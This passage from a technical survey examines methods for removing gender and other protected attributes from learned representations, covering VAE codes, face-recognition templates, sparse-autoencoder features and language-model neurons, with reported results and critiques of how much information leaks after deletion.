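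The comparison may be unfair to FFVAE. Zhang and colleagues tried values between 1.0 and 6.4 for its weights α and γ, whereas Creager and colleagues got their best results on dSprites with α in the hundreds. The right values depend on the data and on how the implementation scales each loss, but such low weights may have left much of the attribute outside the sensitive dimensions. The credit data set is also small. If the test set had 200 applicants, the margin of error for an accuracy of 75% would be about six points.

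### Realigning mixed dimensions

A few labels are sometimes enough to separate factors that a VAE has mixed. Träuble and colleagues tested this on Shapes3D images in which object size and viewing angle were correlated. They used labeled images to find the two latent dimensions that best predicted size and angle, fitted a linear regression from those dimensions to the two factors, and replaced the dimensions with the regression's predictions.

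With 100 labeled images, the average entanglement score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17. A typical pair of uncorrelated factors scored 0.08. Using 10,000 labels lowered the score for size and angle only to 0.15. With a weaker correlation, 100 labels lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10. The linear version fails when no two dimensions isolate the correlated factors, or when a factor such as color has no natural order. A small neural network can do better in these cases.

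Realignment makes the attribute's dimension easier to find and delete, but it can increase leakage. In the earlier example, age and gray hair have a correlation of 0.8, and a VAE encodes roughly their sum and their difference. If the engineer deletes the sum, a probe can still identify the older half of the population with 60% accuracy. If the engineer first realigns the code and then deletes the age dimension, the gray-hair dimension remains, and the probe is 80% accurate. However, the realigned code keeps all the information about gray hair, whereas deleting the sum removes most of it.

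Träuble and colleagues also trained VAEs on pairs of images that differed in only one factor, without labelling which one. These models separated the factors much better, often perfectly, even when the correlation was strong, and unfairness fell sharply. But such pairs are hard to obtain for people because, as the researchers acknowledge, it may be impossible to change someone's sex or race and leave everything else the same.

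### Adding noise to the sensitive block

FairNVT freezes the weights of a large pre-trained image model and adds two sets of small trainable layers, which produce a task block and a sensitive block. It limits the length of the sensitive block's vector, adds Gaussian noise to that vector, and passes both blocks to the downstream classifier.

Training uses two further penalties. The orthogonality penalty is larger when the two blocks point in closer to the same or opposite directions, and when the task block is more statistically dependent on the attribute labels. The fairness penalty is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.

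*FairNVT* reports 93.1% accuracy and a demographic parity distance of 0.091 for predicting smiles on CelebA, with gender as the protected attribute. The same pre-trained model without debiasing had 89.6% accuracy and a distance of 0.164. The fairness penalty alone lowered the distance to 0.111, so it may account for most of the reduction. With only the noise removed, the distance was 0.123.

For predicting whether someone has a big nose, with age as the protected attribute, the fairness penalty alone gave slightly fairer decisions than the full method (a distance of 0.222 compared with 0.229), but the full method was more accurate (83.4% compared with 80.7%).

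The noise hides gender less well than it first appears to. The table gives the balanced accuracy of probes for gender in the smile experiment:

| What the probe receives | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Sensitive block without noise | 99.0 |
| Sensitive block with noise | 50.2 |
| Task block | 68.6 |
| Both blocks, with noise | 51.7 |
| Both blocks, averaging 5 draws of the noise | 62.0 |
| Both blocks, averaging 50 draws of the noise | 92.3 |

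A probe given both blocks scored 51.7%, but it could have reached 68.6% by ignoring the noisy block and using only the task block. The noise evidently made the probe harder to train without removing the information. The true leakage may be higher than 68.6%, because the text of *FairNVT* reports about 80% accuracy for the task block.

FairNVT draws new noise each time it processes a photograph, so averaging over repeated runs cancels out the noise, as with a VAE's sampled codes. Dropping the sensitive block, or replacing it with noise unrelated to the person, would prevent this. Drawing new noise can also change a decision between runs, so a borderline applicant might be approved one day and rejected the next.

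### Labels, retraining and guarantees

Every method needs some attribute labels, but the methods differ in when they need the labels and in how much retraining it takes to protect a new attribute.

| Method | Labels needed for debiasing | To protect a new attribute | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Attribute, after the encoder is trained | Score the dimensions again | Demographic parity if the remaining dimensions are jointly independent of the attribute |
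| Linear erasure | Attribute, after the encoder is trained | Compute a new projection | Linear models with a convex loss cannot learn the attribute from the data used to fit the projection |
| VFAE | Attribute and, in the full model, target | Train a new encoder | Demographic parity if the distributions match exactly |
| Adversarial training | Attribute and usually target | Train a new encoder | None against a stronger probe |
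| DVGE | Attribute and target | Train a new attribute classifier | None |
| Realignment | About 100 examples labeled with both mixed factors | Label the new factors and fit a new regression | None |
| FairNVT | Attribute and target | Train new added layers | None unless the task block is independent of the attribute |

The downstream classifier needs retraining in every case. Linear erasure is the closest substitute for deletion, since it uses the same labels and leaves the encoder unchanged. Computing both and testing each with a nonlinear probe takes little work, and the hair-length example shows why the engineer shouldn't assume that erasure will work better.

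## The same deletion in other learned codes

Deletion can be applied to any vector, so researchers have also tried it on codes that do not come from variational autoencoders. These include the CLIP image and caption vectors described earlier, the vectors inside large models, and the templates that face recognition systems store, where the aim is usually privacy rather than fair decisions.

### Face recognition templates

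A face recognition system converts each photograph into a template, often a vector of 512 numbers, and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their templates are similar enough. Anyone who obtains the templates can train a classifier to predict gender, age or ethnicity from them.

*Suppressing Gender and Age in Face Templates Using Incremental Variable Elimination* (2019) proposed IVE, which trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the attribute, deletes the numbers that contributed most to the predictions, and repeats both steps on the remaining numbers. This repetition corrects a weakness of Jung and colleagues' single random forest, which can underrate two numbers that are copies of each other. Once IVE has deleted one copy, the trees have to rely on the other. The developers reported that in many cases IVE suppressed gender and age to a high degree with a negligible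 loss of recognition.

Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2023) report less favorable results in *Multi-IVE*. They tested a version of IVE on templates from the recognition network ArcFace and found its performance comparable to that in the original study. In each round they deleted one number for sex, one for age and one for ethnicity, and they regularly trained new classifiers on the shortened templates. After they had deleted about 400 of the 512 numbers, a small neural network still predicted sex with about 85% accuracy and age group with about 60%, compared with 50% and 33% for guessing. Deleting numbers in random order hid the attributes just as well. With templates from another network, MagFace, random order hid them better than IVE did.

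Deleting numbers in a random order can work as well as deleting them in a carefully chosen one if every number holds a similar, weak trace of gender. Suppose all 512 numbers have the same small gap between women and men and are independent within each gender, and a probe that uses all of them is 96% accurate. By the formula for weak traces given earlier, a probe that uses one number is only 53% accurate, but a probe that uses all the remaining numbers is still 94% accurate after any 100 deletions and 79% accurate after any 400. Melzi and colleagues' 85% is higher than that 79%.

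Some users of IVE delete far fewer numbers. *Distill and De-bias* (2021), a paper on bias in face verification, used it to shorten 512-number templates to 412, once to hide gender and once to hide skin tone. If ArcFace templates resemble this simple model, most of the information about gender would have remained.

### How well the attacker is prepared

Terhörst, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Evaluation Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, criticized most earlier studies for assuming an attacker with limited knowledge and resources. Their protocols assume that the attacker knows the method and trains several kinds of classifier on altered templates. They also put all of a person's photographs in either the training data or the test data, so that a classifier can't succeed by recognizing people it was trained on.

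One of their suggested measures, the suppression rate, is the fall in the attacker's accuracy divided by the original accuracy. It needs careful reading because if accuracy falls from 96% to 50%, gender is perfectly hidden, but the suppression rate is only 48%.

An attacker can also infer gender without training a classifier. In *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) compared a stolen template with a small database of labeled faces. Similar templates usually come from people of the same gender, and a privacy method that preserves recognition has to preserve much of this similarity. The attack identified gender with up to about 90% accuracy despite two state-of-the-art privacy methods.

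### Deletion compared with a shorter template

Even deletion that ignores gender removes some gender information, because a shorter template holds less information of every kind. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares IVE and Multi-IVE with two controls that use no gender labels. One keeps randomly chosen numbers from the template, and the other keeps the leading principal components, the directions in which the templates vary most. In this comparison, Multi-IVE also deletes principal components, but it uses gender labels to choose them.

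The table gives the balanced accuracy of the most successful of four kinds of attacker. The match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 comparisons between different people.

| What remains of the template | Attacker's accuracy for gender (%) | Match rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96.0 | 97.6 |
| 128 leading components | 93.4 | 97.0 |
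| 128 components left by Multi-IVE | 75.2 | 90.2 |
| 42 leading components | 70.7 | 92.0 |
| 22 leading components | 58.4 | 82.3 |

At the same template length, choosing components by their connection with gender hid far more gender information than choosing them without regard to gender. But keeping only the 42 leading components beat Multi-IVE on both privacy and recognition. Over most of the range, one of the two controls did at least as well as IVE and Multi-IVE, and the three exceptions were all IVE settings. Without such a control, a reported fall in leakage may therefore come from shortening the template.

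Deletion did worst when the attacker's accuracy had to be close to chance. No IVE setting brought that accuracy down to 52.5%, and Multi-IVE kept a match rate of only 15.7% at that level. TEMPER, which trains a linear map of the whole template against a gender classifier, kept 82.4%. As with VAE codes, most of the useful information could be separated from gender, but not by deleting coordinates.

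Face recognition also has a conflict of its own. Öztürk and colleagues point out that a template that identifies a person with certainty also determines that person's recorded gender, so

H(gender | template) = 0

Independence would require this uncertainty to equal H(gender), which is 1 bit when the two groups are the same size. Removing gender completely must therefore reduce recognition accuracy. Identity is an extreme case of a target that correlates with the protected attribute. An attacker who already has a labeled template of someone can match a new template to it, so Öztürk and colleagues measure leakage only for people the attacker has no labels for.

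### Sparse autoencoders

A VAE compresses its input into a few numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead expands a vector from inside a large model into thousands of numbers, called features, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. Researchers use SAEs to interpret models because a single feature often corresponds to a recognizable concept. If one feature stands for women and another for men, an engineer can set both to zero.

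Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic design. For a model's internal vector x, the features h and the reconstruction x̂ are

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D h + b_D

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the matrices W and vectors b are learned. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second adds up the sizes of the features, so it favors using few of them.

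Each feature hᵢ adds a multiple of a fixed direction dᵢ, a column of W_D, to the reconstruction. Setting the features in a group S to zero usually means changing the model's vector to

x′ = x − Σ hᵢdᵢ, summed over the features in S

The new vector has the same number of dimensions as the old one, so the large model can keep using it without retraining. But x′ still contains x − x̂, the part of the original that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If that part reveals gender, deleting features cannot remove that information. VAE codes do not have this problem, because the downstream classifier receives only the code.

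### SAEBench's removal test

Karvonen and colleagues test whether deleting a few features can correct a biased classifier. One version uses short biographies of professors and nurses:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. It learns to rely on both profession and gender.
2. Train a second classifier to predict gender, and find the features that contribute most to its predictions.
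3. Set those features to zero.
4. Test the first classifier, without retraining it, on biographies in which both professions include men and women.

The score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy before the deletion, A_abl is its accuracy afterward, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 65%, 80% and 95%, the score is 0.5, so the deletion recovered half of the lost accuracy. The score is negative if the deletion destroys more information about profession than it gains by hiding gender.

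Setting features to zero is a stricter test of an SAE than pushing them to extreme values. A strong push on a few features can change a model's behavior even if many others represent the same concept, whereas zeroing works fully only if the engineer has found them all. The test is lenient in another respect, because nobody retrains the biased classifier or trains a new probe after the deletion. Gender may therefore still be predictable even when the score is high.

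Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, on two language models. On the larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time, did best, and the original design shown above did worst. The Matryoshka SAE had no such advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M, possibly because that model represents professions and gender less clearly.

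For most designs, adding features made the removal score worse, even though it improved reconstruction. The decline from 16,000 to 65,000 features persisted for most designs when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deletions between 5 and 500, which suggests that it didn't happen simply because 20 deletions are a smaller share of 65,000 features than of 4,000. They suggest feature splitting and feature absorption as other causes.

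In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Suppose an SAE has no general feature for women but has separate ones for groups such as female nurses and female engineers, and the 20 deleted features cover 60% of the women. The remaining features still identify the other 40%. A probe that predicts "woman" whenever one of these is active correctly classifies 40% of the women and all of the men, for a balanced accuracy of 70%. Deletion therefore hides gender completely for some women and not at all for others, whereas in the earlier examples of weak traces, every remaining dimension revealed a little about everyone.

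Feature absorption happens when one concept implies another. Every mother is a woman, so an SAE can use one fewer active feature by letting its "mother" feature represent both concepts and leaving its "woman" feature inactive for mothers. Deleting the "woman" feature then leaves mothers identifiable as women. Such gaps can be hard to predict. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active for 95% of words beginning with S but not for an arbitrary 5%.

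A VAE can similarly spread one factor over several dimensions, although its penalty on information discourages duplicate dimensions. The SAE's penalty on active features can instead favor splitting a feature into many narrow ones, because only a few of them are active at once.

### Deleting gender features from CLIP

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, tested deletion on CLIP's image vectors. To remove gender, they deleted 16 of their SAE's 16,384 features. They then took the 500 photographs that best matched a text query and measured the divergence between the shares of women and men in those results and in the whole collection. If 58% of the collection but 80% of the results show women, the divergence is a little over 0.1.

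The standard method trains a linear probe to predict gender from the features, then zeroes the features with the largest weights. Stylist instead selects the features whose distributions differ most between women and men. Projection removes from every image vector the directions that the SAE's encoder uses to detect the selected features, instead of zeroing those features. The table gives the results on CelebA. The last column is the AUC for predicting hair color in the lowest-scoring combination of gender and hair color.

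| Selection | Removal | Divergence | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Linear probe | Zeroing | 0.260 | 0.521 |
| Stylist | Zeroing | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Stylist | Projection | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Stylist | Projection along one weighted direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |

The standard recipe more than doubled the average divergence and left hair color almost unpredictable in the worst group. The divergence varied widely, with a margin of ±0.154, so the recipe may not always be worse than doing nothing. On the FairFace photographs, the recipe reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.057. FairFace has no hair-color labels, so the recipe's effect on hair-color prediction there is unknown.

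With better selection, zeroing reduced the divergence on CelebA, but the worst-group AUC stayed near 0.53. Bărbălau and colleagues attribute such losses to features that mix gender with other human characteristics. One feature may stand for "human and male" and another for "human and female", so removing both also removes information about hair. The same thing happens when a VAE dimension mixes gender with something the downstream classifier needs.

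To solve this, they combine the selected features into one direction, with positive weights for one gender and negative weights for the other. The shared "human" part largely cancels, leaving the difference between male and female. Projection along this direction preserved nearly all of the worst-group AUC but reduced the divergence by only about 30%.

In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also avoid zeroing, because they consider pruning features too aggressive. For each profession, they compute the difference between the average SAE features of men's and women's biographies, then shift the image generator's text vector along that difference. Every prompt about nurses gets the same shift, so "male nurse" and "female nurse" remain distinguishable. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images whose gender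 contradicted the prompt fell from 0.84% to 0.06%. This method suits a generator that should follow the gender stated in a prompt, but a probe can still detect gender in the shifted vectors.

### Neurons that encode both stereotypes and facts

Language models also need to encode some facts about gender. A model that completes "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" relies on a stereotype, but the same completion for "The woman is nice, isn't" follows from the meaning of "woman". *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tested whether deletion can remove the stereotyped behavior without damaging the factual one.

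They worked with individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B instead of SAE features. They scored how much each neuron contributed to stereotyped predictions, then set the 10 or 50 highest-scoring neurons to zero. For Llama, the table shows how the model divided its probability among the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they" or "person". The expected gender is the stereotypical one on stereotype prompts and the correct one on factual prompts.

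| Neurons deleted | Stereotype: expected (%) | Stereotype: opposite (%) | Stereotype: neutral (%) | Factual: expected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 63.6 | 26.4 | 10.0 | 90.1 |
| 50 | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 | 79.9 |

Deleting 50 neurons lowered the probability of the stereotypical answer by about 21 points and that of the correct answer on factual prompts by about 12 points. On the stereotype prompts, the lost probability went to neutral words rather than to the opposite gender. Olmo's factual predictions also changed significantly.

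The overlap extends beyond single neurons to circuits, the networks of connections that a model uses for a particular task. Veloso and Schütze found that the circuit Llama used to predict gender from stereotypes was enough to reproduce its behavior when it predicted gender from pronouns, a factual task.

In the VAE experiments, the downstream classifier was supposed to ignore gender in every decision, and deletion did harm only by removing other useful information. In a language model, the correct output sometimes depends on gender, so even a deletion that removed only gender would cause errors. A benchmark that contains only stereotype prompts would not detect these errors, and a model that no longer connected "woman" with "she" could even appear less biased on it. Veloso and Schütze therefore recommend testing factual gender alongside stereotypes.
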